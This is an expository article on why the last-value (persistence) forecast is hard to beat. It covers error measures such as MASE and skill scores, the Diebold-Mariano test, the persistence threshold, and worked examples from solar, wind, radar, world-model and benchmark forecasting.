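# When the last observation is the best forecast: how persistence, trend and dispersion decide whether other methods can beat it

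## The last-value forecast and how other methods are scored against it

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly sales, daily temperature or weekly hospital admissions. Forecasting means using the record so far to predict future values, and the simplest way is to repeat the latest value. If a shop sold 34 boxes this quarter, the last-value forecast is 34 for next quarter and 34 for the quarter after that. Economists call this the no-change or random-walk forecast, meteorologists call it persistence, and most textbooks call it the naive forecast.

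The last-value forecast requires no calculation and no theory of what drives the series, yet it is hard to improve on. Morlidge (2014), whose result appears in *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, found that across several businesses half of the forecasts did no better than the last value. A more elaborate method is therefore worth using only if it forecasts better than this one, and that comparison is easier to get wrong than it looks.

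### Four simple forecasts and their rivals

Write y₁, y₂, …, yₜ for the observations so far and ŷₜ₊ₕ for the forecast, made at time t, of the value h steps later. The number h is the horizon. Four forecasts need no more than a line of arithmetic:

- last value: ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ
- seasonal last value: ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ, where m is the number of seasons in a cycle (4 for quarters, 12 for months); beyond one cycle, the latest cycle simply repeats
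- drift: ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ + h × (yₜ − y₁)/(t − 1), the last value plus the average past change, once per step ahead
- mean: ŷₜ₊ₕ = (y₁ + … + yₜ)/t, which meteorologists call climatology

The drift forecast amounts to drawing a straight line from the first observation to the last and extending it, so the observations in between do not affect the forecast.

An invented shop sold 20, 30, 40 and 26 boxes in the four quarters of its first year and 24, 36, 46 and 34 in its second. For those two years, the last value is 34, the mean is 32, and the average change is (34 − 20)/7 = 2 boxes a quarter. In its third year, the shop sold 28, 38, 50 and 36.

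| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 7 |
| Seasonal last value | 24 | 36 | 46 | 34 | 3 |
| Drift | 36 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 6 |
| Mean | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Actual sales | 28 | 38 | 50 | 36 | |

Each forecast is the best possible one for some kind of series. The mean is optimal when values scatter at random around a fixed level. The last value is optimal for a random walk, a series in which every new value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. The drift forecast is optimal when a constant is also added to each step, and the seasonal version is optimal when each value equals the one a full cycle earlier plus an unpredictable step. Real series rarely fit any of these descriptions exactly. Whether the last value beats the mean, for instance, depends on how closely neighbouring values resemble each other.

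The more elaborate methods fall into a few families. Exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of all past observations, with weights that shrink steadily with age. The newest observation gets the smoothing weight, α, and when α = 1 the method is the last-value forecast. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict from a few recent values and a few recent forecast errors, often after replacing the series with the changes between successive values. The Theta method averages two forecasts, one from a straight line fitted to the history and the other from exponential smoothing of a copy of the series with its deviations from that line exaggerated.

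Machine-learning models, such as random forests and neural networks, learn a flexible rule from many examples of a stretch of history and what came after it, often pooling thousands of series. Pre-trained forecasting models pool the most series. A developer trains one large neural network on a very large collection, and users apply it to new series without further training.

### The error is the change

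The error of a forecast is the actual value minus the predicted one. (Some textbooks subtract the other way round, as the chapter *Error measures* does; squares and absolute values come out the same.) For the last-value forecast the error is therefore

yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ,

which is just the change in the series over the horizon. For any quantity, the average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so

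mean squared error of the last value = variance of the change + (mean change)².

The shop's seven quarter-to-quarter changes were 10, 10, −14, −2, 12, 10 and −12. Their mean is 2 and their mean square is 112.6, which is the sum of a variance of 108.6 and a squared mean of 4. Knowing the average growth exactly would have reduced the last-value forecast's mean squared error by only 4. Nearly all of the error came from the seasonal swings, so a method that misses them cannot help much, however well it captures the trend.

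The same identity says what a rival must do. Any forecast at all has the form "last value plus a predicted change", even if its inventor never thought of it that way. Call the predicted change d and the actual change Δ. The rival's error is Δ − d, while the error of the last value is Δ, because the last value amounts to predicting a change of zero. On a single occasion the rival comes closer only if d has the same sign as Δ and is less than twice its size. If sales rise by 2, a forecast of +3 wins and a forecast of +5 loses, though both have the direction right. Over many occasions, with squared errors, the rival wins when

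average of (Δ × d) > ½ × average of d².

A method can fail this condition in two ways. Its predicted changes may be unrelated to the actual ones, in which case the left side is about zero and larger predicted changes only add to the error. Or they may point in the right direction but be too large, which happens when the method mistakes chance patterns in the history for regularities.

The possible gain over the last value is also limited. If the predictable part of the change accounts for a share R of its mean square, the best possible method has a root mean squared error √(1 − R) times that of the last value. When R is 0.1, the ratio is 0.95. Even when R is 0.5, the error is only 29 per cent lower.

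### Accurate, and hard to beat

The last value is an accurate forecast when the series changes little, and it is hard to beat when the changes are hard to predict. People often confuse these two properties, but either can hold without the other.

If a reservoir 80 metres deep falls by 2 centimetres every day of a dry summer, repeating yesterday's level gives an error of only 0.025 per cent. The last value is still a poor forecast, because subtracting 2 centimetres from it gives the exact level. If a share's price moves by 3 per cent on a typical day, in directions nobody can anticipate, the last-value forecast has a percentage error more than a hundred times larger, but no other method beats it.

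Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, uses "accuracy" for agreement between forecast and outcome and "skill" for accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, such as persistence or climatology. A forecaster in a calm climate may be very accurate with hardly any skill. In economics, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) similarly noted in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* that series with large changes over the forecast horizon are harder to predict, so a comparison across series has to allow for the amount of change. A model with an average error of 1 per cent may therefore be excellent or useless, depending on how much the series changes.

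### Relative error, skill score and MASE

The relative error of a method is its average error over some set of periods divided by the average error of the last-value forecast over the same periods. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the last-value forecast. For the shop's third year, the seasonal last-value forecast has a relative error of 3/7, or 0.43, and the mean forecast has 8/7, or 1.14. A relative error close to 1 does not necessarily mean a method is poor, because random variation limits how low any method's error can go.

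It is much better to average each method's errors first and then divide the averages than to divide the errors period by period and average the ratios. In the second procedure the divisor is the last-value forecast's error, which is the change in the series, and it is zero whenever the series doesn't change. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) pointed out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that such ratios have an undefined mean and an infinite variance. They tested a range of popular measures on three ordinary series, including Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of an industrial lubricant, and most of the measures produced infinite or undefined values in at least one case.

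A skill score is the same comparison turned upside down:

skill = 1 − (error of the method / error of the reference).

A skill score of 0 means no better than the reference, 1 means perfect, and negative values mean worse. The same forecasts can get different scores depending on the reference and the error measure, so anyone quoting a skill score should name both. For the shop, the seasonal last value scores 0.57 against persistence and 0.63 against climatology in absolute errors. Its score against persistence rises to 0.87 with squared errors, which give more weight to persistence's miss of 16 boxes in the third quarter.

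The measure that Hyndman and Koehler proposed in place of the older ones is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides by something else:

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecast / average of |yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁| over the history.

The divisor in MASE is the average absolute one-step error that the last-value forecast would have made before the test period began. For seasonal data, analysts often use the error of the seasonal last-value forecast instead. The divisor is zero only if the whole history is constant, so MASE can almost always be calculated, and it can be averaged across series in different units. For the shop, the one-step divisor is 70/7 = 10 boxes.

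| Third year | Relative error | Skill against last value | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Seasonal last value | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Drift | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 1.14 | −0.14 | 0.80 |

The mean forecast has a MASE below 1 but is still less accurate than the last-value forecast, whose MASE is 0.70. A MASE below 1 therefore doesn't show that a method beats the last value. With the seasonal scale, which is 6 boxes for this history, the last value's MASE rises to 1.17, even though the forecasts are the same.

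The more common mistake is the opposite one, reading a MASE above 1 as a loss to the last-value forecast. The scale is a one-step error, but the forecast may look a year ahead. In a random walk the steps are independent, so their variances add, and the typical change over h steps is √h times the typical change over one. The last-value forecast therefore has an expected MASE of 2 at four steps ahead and 3 at nine. Averaged over horizons of 1 to 12 months, its expected MASE is about 2.44. A method with a MASE of 1.95 on such a test has a relative error of 1.95/2.44 = 0.80, a 20 per cent improvement on the last-value forecast, even though its MASE makes it look nearly twice as bad. That improvement would be remarkable if the series were close to a random walk.

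The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a method's test error by the last-value forecast's average one-step error on the training data. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that this gives the last-value forecast an easier task when the method forecasts several steps ahead. The mismatch also makes MASE values incomparable between datasets with different horizons. One remedy is to compute the denominator at the same horizon as the forecasts. An easier one is to report the last-value forecast's own MASE on the test period alongside the other methods'. For a single series, dividing a method's MASE by the last-value forecast's MASE cancels the scale and gives the method's error relative to the last-value forecast. Across many series, the cancellation is only approximate because each series has its own scale.

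### Testing on periods the method has not met

All of these scores can mislead if the method was fitted to the same data used to judge it. A flexible model can reproduce past data almost perfectly and still have no predictive value. Analysts therefore use out-of-sample testing, in which they hold back the end of the series, fit the method to the earlier data, and score its forecasts against the part they held back.

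A single split is unreliable because an outlier or a level shift in the held-back part can make a poor model win once (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). It also yields only one error for each horizon. In rolling-origin testing, the analyst repeats the exercise from successive starting points. With 60 months of data and a horizon of three months, the analyst can forecast months 49 to 51 from month 48, then months 50 to 52 from month 49, and so on up to an origin at month 57. That gives ten errors at each horizon. The analyst can let the history grow with each step or drop the oldest month every time a new one arrives. Dropping the oldest month suits series whose distant past no longer resembles the present.

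It is best to report results separately for each horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that short-run dependence may dominate a forecast one step ahead and be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. A single average over all horizons mixes these two different tests of a method.

Rolling the origin also creates new ways to use future information by accident. If the analyst smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it, information from the test period leaks into the history. For example, a centred moving average for June includes part of July. Timing causes subtler leaks. A one-day-ahead model that uses today's full totals cannot run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five see its forecast only on the day it covers. The last-value forecast should likewise use the last value that was available when somebody had to make the forecast.

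### Is the difference more than luck?

Suppose a method has a relative error of 0.97 over a hundred forecasts. It may be slightly better than the last value, or it may have been lucky. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast one takes the loss of the first method (its absolute or squared error, say) minus the loss of the second. This gives a single series of differences. If the two methods are equally good, its true mean is zero, and the test asks how far the observed mean lies from zero in units of its standard error:

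DM = mean difference / √(V/n),

where n is the number of forecasts and V measures the variability of the differences. Beyond about ±1.96, chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in twenty.

Suppose a rival method's absolute error is 0.05 lower than the last-value forecast's on average over 100 one-month forecasts, and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the DM statistic is 1 in absolute value. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about a third of the time. With 400 months and the same mean and standard deviation, the statistic would be 2, and the advantage would begin to look like more than chance. Detecting small gains over the last value takes longer records than many published comparisons have.

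V is harder to estimate for forecasts several steps ahead. A three-month forecast made in January and another made in February share the surprises of March and April, so their errors are related and the differences are not independent. The test allows for this by adding covariances between neighbouring differences: V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. In a short record these estimates are rough. If γ₀ is 1 and the next two come out at −0.4 and −0.3, V is −0.4, and the test cannot take its square root. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) showed that this often happens at the sample sizes researchers use, and compared several remedies, including estimators of V that are never negative.

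Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports MASE because it fits the Diebold-Mariano (DM) framework, while various other criteria lack the statistical properties that the test requires. For one series, MASE divides every absolute error by the same constant, which rescales the differences and their standard error equally and leaves the DM statistic unchanged.

### The forecast that runs one step late

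Many papers and tutorials skip all this and print a chart in which the forecasts lie almost on top of the actual series. For one-step forecasts, such a chart is close to worthless as evidence. The last-value forecast, updated every period, is the series itself moved one step to the right, so it reproduces every peak and trough at the right height, one period late.

In a series with the values 10, 14, 9, 15 and 11, the last-value forecasts for the second to fifth periods are 10, 14, 9 and 15. On a chart they seem to follow the data closely, but their errors are 4, −5, 6 and −4, an average absolute error of 4.75 in a series whose range is 6. A flat line at 12, a level that a longer history might suggest, seems to fit badly on the chart, but its average absolute error is 2.25. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that people looking at the chart judge the horizontal gap between the curves, which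 is only one period, whereas the forecast error is the vertical gap.

Hewamalage and colleagues also tested a simulated random walk, where the last value is the best forecast. Using rolling-origin testing, they fitted a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network to the changes in the series. All three models' forecasts followed the data one step behind, much as the last-value forecast did, and a reader could not have ranked the four from the chart alone. The root mean squared error was 0.96 for the last value, 0.98 for the neural network, 1.00 for the support vector machine and 1.01 for the random forest. Relative to the last value, the three models' errors therefore ranged from 1.02 to 1.05.

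On a series close to a random walk, even a good method will trail the data, because most of each step is unpredictable. A lag therefore does not prove that a model is merely copying the last value, and a good method may beat the last-value forecast by only a few per cent. A plot of the predicted change against the actual change is more informative. The predicted changes of a method that copies are all near zero whatever the series did next, while the points for a method with skill slope upwards.

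A last-value forecast that is made once and never updated is a horizontal line. For a random walk, this line has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast, and adding realistic-looking fluctuations would make the error larger. Practitioners sometimes mistake the flat line for a software fault because no real series stays flat.

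## Persistence: when the last value beats the average

Unlike a random walk, many series, such as the flow of a river, the temperature of a room or the share of trains that run late, keep returning to roughly the same average over a long record. For these series, whether the average or the last value is the better forecast depends on persistence, the tendency of neighbouring values to be alike. The autocorrelation at lag h, written ρ, measures persistence as the correlation between the series and itself h steps earlier.

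### The threshold at one half

Suppose the series has a stable mean μ and a stable variance σ². The mean forecast misses by yₜ₊ₕ − μ, so its mean squared error is σ² at every horizon. The last-value forecast misses by the change, yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance here is ρσ². Therefore

mean squared error of the last value = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

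The last value's expected squared error, 2σ²(1 − ρ), is below the average's σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. An autocorrelation of 0.4 is easy to see on a chart, but the last value's squared error is then 1.2σ², 20% higher than the average's. The last value includes a chance departure from the mean, and using it as the forecast keeps all of that departure. On average only a fraction ρ of it remains h steps later, so keeping all of it gives a larger error than ignoring it when ρ is below 0.5.

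A forecaster need not choose between all and nothing. Take the forecast μ + w(yₜ − μ), which keeps a fraction w of the current departure. Its mean squared error is

σ²(1 − 2wρ + w²) = σ²[(1 − ρ²) + (w − ρ)²].

The second bracket is zero when w = ρ, so the best mix puts weight ρ on the last value and 1 − ρ on the mean, and its error is σ²(1 − ρ²). If a river's flow averages 10 units and is 16 today, with ρ = 0.7, the best forecast is 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 14.2. Using only the last value means w = 1, and using only the mean means w = 0. Each adds σ²(w − ρ)² to the error of the best mix, so the two are equally accurate when ρ = 0.5.

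The last value's squared error, 2σ²(1 − ρ), is 2/(1 + ρ) times that of the best mix, σ²(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | Last value (σ²) | Mean (σ²) | Best mix (σ²) | Last value ÷ best mix | Best mix's relative error, root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
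| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.0199 | 1.005 | 0.997 |

At ρ = 0.9 the mean has five times the squared error of the last value, and the best mix improves on the last value by only 5 per cent in squared error, or 2.5 per cent in root mean square. The mix is still the last value plus a predicted change, −(1 − ρ)(yₜ − μ), which is a partial return towards the mean. This predicted change accounts for a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the mean square of the actual change, which is a half when ρ is 0 and almost nothing when ρ is near 1. Pure scatter around a fixed level is therefore the easiest case in which to beat the last value. The table assumes that the forecaster knows μ and ρ, and the error from estimating them from a short history can outweigh the small gains in its bottom rows.

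Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, set out the squared errors of all three forecasts and the resulting skill scores. The conditions under which the last value beats climatology, and the proof that a mix beats both, had been published about three decades earlier. Murphy was surprised that these results had hardly affected how forecasters checked their work, since most agreed in principle that the reference should be the most accurate naive method.

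The choice of reference matters most near ρ = 0.5. A weather model with a squared error of 0.8σ² then has a skill score of 0.2 against both climatology and the last value, but −0.07 against the best mix of the two, which has an error of 0.75σ². Murphy therefore expected many operational forecasts to lose part of their reported skill if the mix became the standard. In solar power, *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) notes that recent guidance recommends reporting skill scores routinely, and lists the last value and climatology as common references.

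### How the horizon erodes the advantage

The last value's accuracy as a forecast depends on the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, which usually falls as the horizon lengthens. In the simplest model it falls geometrically, from φ at one step to φʰ at h steps. For φ = 0.9, the squared errors, in units of σ², change with the horizon as follows.

| Horizon h | ρ | Last value | Mean | Best mix |
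|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The last value forecasts better than the mean for only the first six steps. With φ = 0.7 it does so for one step, and with φ = 0.99 for 68. As the horizon grows, the last value's squared error approaches 2σ², twice that of the mean, while the best mix of the two gradually approaches the mean forecast.

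Climate forecasters use such a fading mix. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) describes how the International Research Institute for Climate and Society predicted sea temperatures outside the tropics. The institute took last month's departure from normal and shrank it towards zero with an e-folding time of three months, so 37 per cent of it remained after three months. The weight on the last observation is 0.72 after one month, 0.51 after two and 0.14 after six. If those weights match the true autocorrelations, the undamped last value beats climatology for two months and does worse from the third.

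El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, has a more elaborate reference forecast. Knaff and Landsea introduced it in 1997 and named it CLIPER, from "climatology" and "persistence". CLIPER is a linear regression on the latest departure from normal, averaged over one, three or five months, and on its recent trend. It can also use data from neighbouring parts of the Pacific and an index of air pressure. It adds a further predictor only if that predictor explains at least 2.5 per cent more of the variance. If no predictor qualifies, it forecasts climatology.

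Knaff and Landsea meant CLIPER as a "no skill" control that physical ocean models should beat. Lloyd-Hughes, Saunders and Rockett (2004), in *A Consolidated CLIPER Model for Improved August–September ENSO Prediction Skill*, nonetheless call it arguably one of the more successful El Niño models. They tested it on August–September sea temperatures in 1952–2002, each time fitting it without the five years around the target. For forecasts made at the end of July, its skill, the reduction in squared error relative to climatology, was about 90 per cent, and repeating the last value did about as well. For forecasts made four months earlier, CLIPER's skill was still about 20 per cent, but the last value was worse than climatology in three of the four Pacific regions. The last value's skill is 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the autocorrelation, so ρ had fallen below one half in those three regions. These estimates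 are uncertain because there are only 51 forecasts for each lead. At three to six months, the 95 per cent interval for CLIPER's skill was 30 to 60 percentage points wide.

The Pacific also departs from the textbook model because its persistence varies by season, which matters for other series too. Its temperatures persist least from March to May, which climate scientists call the spring predictability barrier. It is therefore fairly easy to forecast winter from summer but hard to forecast summer from winter, even the same number of months ahead. A single ρ for each horizon hides this difference.

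### When the same point in the last cycle is a better guide

In a seasonal series, the autocorrelation rises again at a lag of one full cycle, because this July resembles last July more than it resembles last January. For a horizon h of up to one cycle of m steps, the seasonal last-value forecast has a squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρₘ), against 2σ²(1 − ρₕ) for the plain last value, so the seasonal forecast has the smaller error whenever ρₘ is above ρₕ. In the shop's first two years, the sample autocorrelation was 0.11 at one quarter and 0.36 at four. Eight observations are far too few to trust those figures, but their order agrees with the third year, when the seasonal forecast was much more accurate.

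These two forecasts can also be mixed. Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, derive the weight on the last value that minimises the squared error, with the rest going to the value one cycle back:

weight = [1 + ρₕ − ρₘ − ρₘ₋ₕ] / [2(1 − ρₘ₋ₕ)].

If ρₕ is 0.6, ρₘ is 0.8 and the correlation between the two past values (ρₘ₋ₕ) is 0.5, the weight on the last value is 0.3. The squared error is 0.80σ² for the last value, 0.40σ² for the seasonal last value and 0.31σ² for the mix.

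Much of the change in solar power within a day comes from the sun's known path, so forecasters often use a method called smart persistence. They divide the measured sunlight by the amount a clear sky would give at that moment, and assume that this ratio will stay the same. If the sunlight at ten o'clock is 300 watts per square metre and a clear sky would give 600, the ratio is 0.5. If a clear sky would give 900 at noon, the noon forecast is 450. This is still a last-value forecast, but of the ratio, which excludes the predictable part of the change.

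Voyant and colleagues tested such rules on half-hourly sunlight at 68 Spanish weather stations, forecasting 30 minutes to 6 hours ahead. They estimated the correlations from two years of data and scored the forecasts on a third year. Rules that used the daily cycle beat their plain counterparts, and the gap widened with the horizon. A simplified mix, with weight (1 + ρₕ)/2 on the last value and the rest on the previous day's value, performed well at all horizons and needed no clear-sky model. Its derivation assumes that the correlation with the previous day is negligible, which is odd for sunlight, so the support for this mix comes more from the data than from the theory. A small neural network given the previous 48 hours of data was more accurate than all the simple rules at every horizon.

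### Solar, wind and rain, hour by hour

Forecasting tomorrow's solar output is a harder test than forecasting the next few hours. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compares three references: the output 24 hours earlier, the average for the month and hour, and a form of smart persistence. In rolling-origin testing, smart persistence had a root mean squared error of 18.6 per cent in daylight hours, against 22.3 per cent for the best of the others. When the test days were picked at random, with training days on both sides of them, the errors were almost equal, at 18.1 and 18.2 per cent.

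That version of smart persistence rescales the previous day's ratio with the weather product's sunlight for the target day, so it uses more than past values. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* instead carries over the ratio from 48 hours before the target, which a forecaster already knows at noon when predicting the following afternoon.

Whether a model can beat persistence at forecasting irradiance over the next 15 minutes depends on the day's weather. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* (2026) compares smart persistence with neural networks that also take photographs of the sky as input. On steady days the networks' errors were small, but their skill scores were mostly below 0 because smart persistence had even smaller errors. On days of shifting cloud, the networks' errors were larger, but so were their skill scores. Steady days have little change to predict,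 so any fluctuation a network adds makes its forecast worse than smart persistence. Photographs of approaching cloud contain information about coming changes that the last value doesn't.

Wind has a weaker daily rhythm than sunlight, so the last value stays hard to beat for longer. In *ECTO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own neural network of the same name and nine other deep-learning models at three wind farms. The data came every 15 minutes, and the table gives squared errors averaged over all steps up to four hours ahead.

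| Wind farm | Last value | ECTO | ECTO's reduction | Other models that lost to the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 megawatts | 0.427 | 0.366 | 14% | 0 of 9 |
| 66 megawatts | 0.144 | 0.131 | 9% | 5 of 9 |
| 200 megawatts (Xinjiang) | 0.308 | 0.273 | 11% | 6 of 9 |

Li and colleagues compared seven models at two of the farms for forecasts eight hours ahead, and all seven beat the last value at both. ECTO's advantage grew to 17 per cent.

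Part of ECTO's advantage over the last value comes from moving the forecast back towards the average, which needs no neural network. At the 99-megawatt farm, the last value explained 64.8 per cent of the variance over four hours and 43.5 per cent over eight. The last value explains 2ρ − 1 of the variance, where ρ is the average autocorrelation, so ρ must have been about 0.82 over four hours and 0.72 over eight. The best mix of last value and mean explains ρ², which would be 68 per cent and 51 per cent. ECTO explained 70 per cent over four hours, and its squared error over eight hours corresponds to about 53 per cent. By this arithmetic, the mix would deliver more than half of ECTO's gain at four hours and about four fifths of it at eight. A real mix would do somewhat worse, because the farm's future average output would have to be estimated from the past.

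In rain radar forecasting, the crossover happens on a scale of minutes. *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* (2026) compares a neural network with a forecast that repeats the latest radar image. The errors are in dBZ, a logarithmic measure of radar echo strength.

| Minutes ahead | Last picture | Neural network | Network's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
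| 7.5 | 2.32 | 3.41 | 1.47 |
| 31 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 0.99 |
| 54 | 4.80 | 4.42 | 0.92 |
| 85 | 5.46 | 4.75 | 0.87 |

The paper treats the network's early loss to the last value as expected, because storms have not yet had time to evolve. That would explain a tie, but not an error 47 per cent larger. A network that predicted the change from the latest picture, rather than a whole new picture, could match the last value by predicting no change.

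### Copying the last frame

The same problem arises in newer work on world models for robots, which are neural networks that predict what an agent will observe next from what it observes now and what it does. Most of them compress each camera frame into a long list of numbers and predict the next list. Their developers often report the share of variance that the predictions explain. Copying the current list forward scores 2ρ − 1 on this measure, and ρ is often close to 1 because the frames are only a fraction of a second apart.

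Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, measured how well copying the last value scores on four released world models. Copying explained more than half of the variance in 28 of 38 combinations of model, simulated environment and scoring method. They had first noticed the problem in their own navigation model, which explained 97.94 per cent of the variance. Copying explained 99.62 per cent, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying. In another pair of their models, the one that scored 0.94 was far worse than copying, while the one that scored 0.87 was far better.

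All four released models beat copying on every visual measure, and DINO-WM, the best known, had skill scores against copying of 0.74 to 1.00. Copying did better in only one case, predicting the agent's own physical state in one environment, where it explained 97.9 per cent of the variance and JEPA-WM explained 95.6 per cent. Surazhsky and colleagues have not found the cause and do not rule out a fault in their test code.

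A high score for copying doesn't always reflect persistence over time. For DINO-WM in one maze environment, copying scored 0.98 under one scoring method and −0.33 under another. The first method counted permanent differences between the numbers in the list as variance to explain, and copying reproduces them perfectly. Pooling many series can cause the same problem. Across a thousand shops of very different sizes, this week's sales may correlate at 0.99 with last week's even if each shop's sales only scatter randomly around its own level. Each shop's mean would then be a better forecast than its last value, even though the pooled correlation is far above one half.

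Surazhsky and colleagues also give a reason to measure the autocorrelation at every horizon rather than extrapolate it. In published tests of robot force forecasting, copying the last value scored 0.65 one step ahead, which implies an autocorrelation (ρ) of 0.825. If ρ decayed geometrically, it would be 0.46 at four steps, and copying would have a negative score. Copying actually scored 0.24 at four steps, because ρ fell more slowly, to 0.62.

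Of 20 recent world-model papers that they examined, 14 reported the quality of predictions and 11 of those gave no simple reference at all.

### Last month's score as a forecast

A language model's scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, form a time series if the questions are dated. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) compared forecasts of a model's pass rate on the next month's problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows monthly. They used results for 28 models on 1,055 problems. The previous month's pass rate had the lowest average absolute error, 0.085, against 0.155 for the average of all earlier months, which is how benchmarks usually summarise a model. A straight-line trend was about as accurate as the last value. ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Chronos-2, a pre-trained forecasting model, were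 less accurate.

The result did not hold on the ten other benchmarks that Thomas and colleagues could date by month. There the last value still beat the average, with an error of 0.0174 against 0.0216, but exponential smoothing and Chronos-2 did better, with relative errors of 0.79 and 0.77. When a monthly score contains much sampling noise, copying it exactly makes a poor forecast, even if the most recent months are the most informative.

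### Where autocorrelation misleads

The threshold of one half only compares the last value with the mean. On some series, the last value can beat the mean and still be much worse than another forecast. Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, forecast how fast a computer processor ran while it executed different programs. They compared the last value, the mean (which they call "naïve", the usual name for the last value), ARIMA and a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past stretch most similar to the present and predicts what came after it. The errors below are MASE values for one-step forecasts.

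| Series | Last value | Mean | ARIMA | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matrix loop | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Compiler | 1.14 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Linear-algebra program, fifth phase | 1.00 | 20.87 | 2.37 | 0.72 |

In the matrix loop the processor's speed oscillates quickly, and the mean easily beats the last value. Garland and colleagues describe the extreme case, a wave that jumps between two levels at every observation. Its autocorrelation at one step is −1, so the last value's squared error is 4σ², against σ² for the mean. The formula for the best mix of the two still works there, because a weight of −1 on the last value reflects it about the mean and gives a perfect forecast. The formula does not capture the matrix loop, where the nearest-neighbour method was twenty times as accurate as the last value, because the loop follows a nearly exact but curved rule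 and autocorrelation measures only straight-line resemblance. By contrast, the fifth phase of the linear-algebra program stays at one level for a long time before moving to another, so an average over the whole past lies far from the current level.

High autocorrelation has several causes, and the last value is the best forecast under only one of them. In series of 100 observations, the one-step autocorrelation is typically about 0.95 for a random walk, and it is 0.97 for both a straight line that rises by 1 at every step and a smooth wave that repeats every 26 steps. All three are well above the threshold, and the last value beats the mean by a wide margin in each series.

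For the random walk, no forecast improves on the last value. For the line, the last value is always off by 1, and the drift forecast is exactly right. The best-mix formula makes the forecast worse here because a line has no stable mean. At the hundredth observation the average is 50.5, so the formula pulls the forecast back to 98.5, while the next value is 101. For the wave, the next departure from the mean equals 1.94 times the latest departure minus the one before it. Two past values are therefore enough for a perfect forecast, but mixing the last value with the mean reduces root mean squared error by less than 1 per cent.

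These series differ in their changes, not their levels. The random walk's changes average zero and are unrelated to one another. The line's changes are all +1. The wave's changes have an autocorrelation of 0.97, so one rise is usually followed by another.

In a series with a stable mean, the autocorrelation between successive changes follows from the first two autocorrelations of the levels:

[2ρ₁ − 1 − ρ₂] / [2(1 − ρ₁)].

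Two series can both have ρ₁ = 0.9, which gives the last value a squared error of 0.2σ² in each, but differ in ρ₂. If ρ₂ is 0.81, as geometric decay implies, successive changes correlate at −0.05 and the best linear forecast has a relative error of 0.97. If ρ₂ is 0.70, successive changes correlate at +0.5 and a forecast from the latest two values has a relative error of 0.79.

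## Dispersion: noise around a level and lasting changes of level

Businesses often judge how hard a product is to forecast by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its sales divided by their mean. This measure treats all departures from the mean the same way, whether they disappear the next month or last for years. For the last-value forecast, how long the departures last matters more than how large they are.

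### Equal spread, unequal changes

Suppose two series both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and so a coefficient of variation of 0.2. The values of one are independent, while neighbouring values of the other have an autocorrelation of 0.95. Using the last value as the forecast gives a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is 800 for the independent series and 40 for the persistent one. The table gives the square roots.

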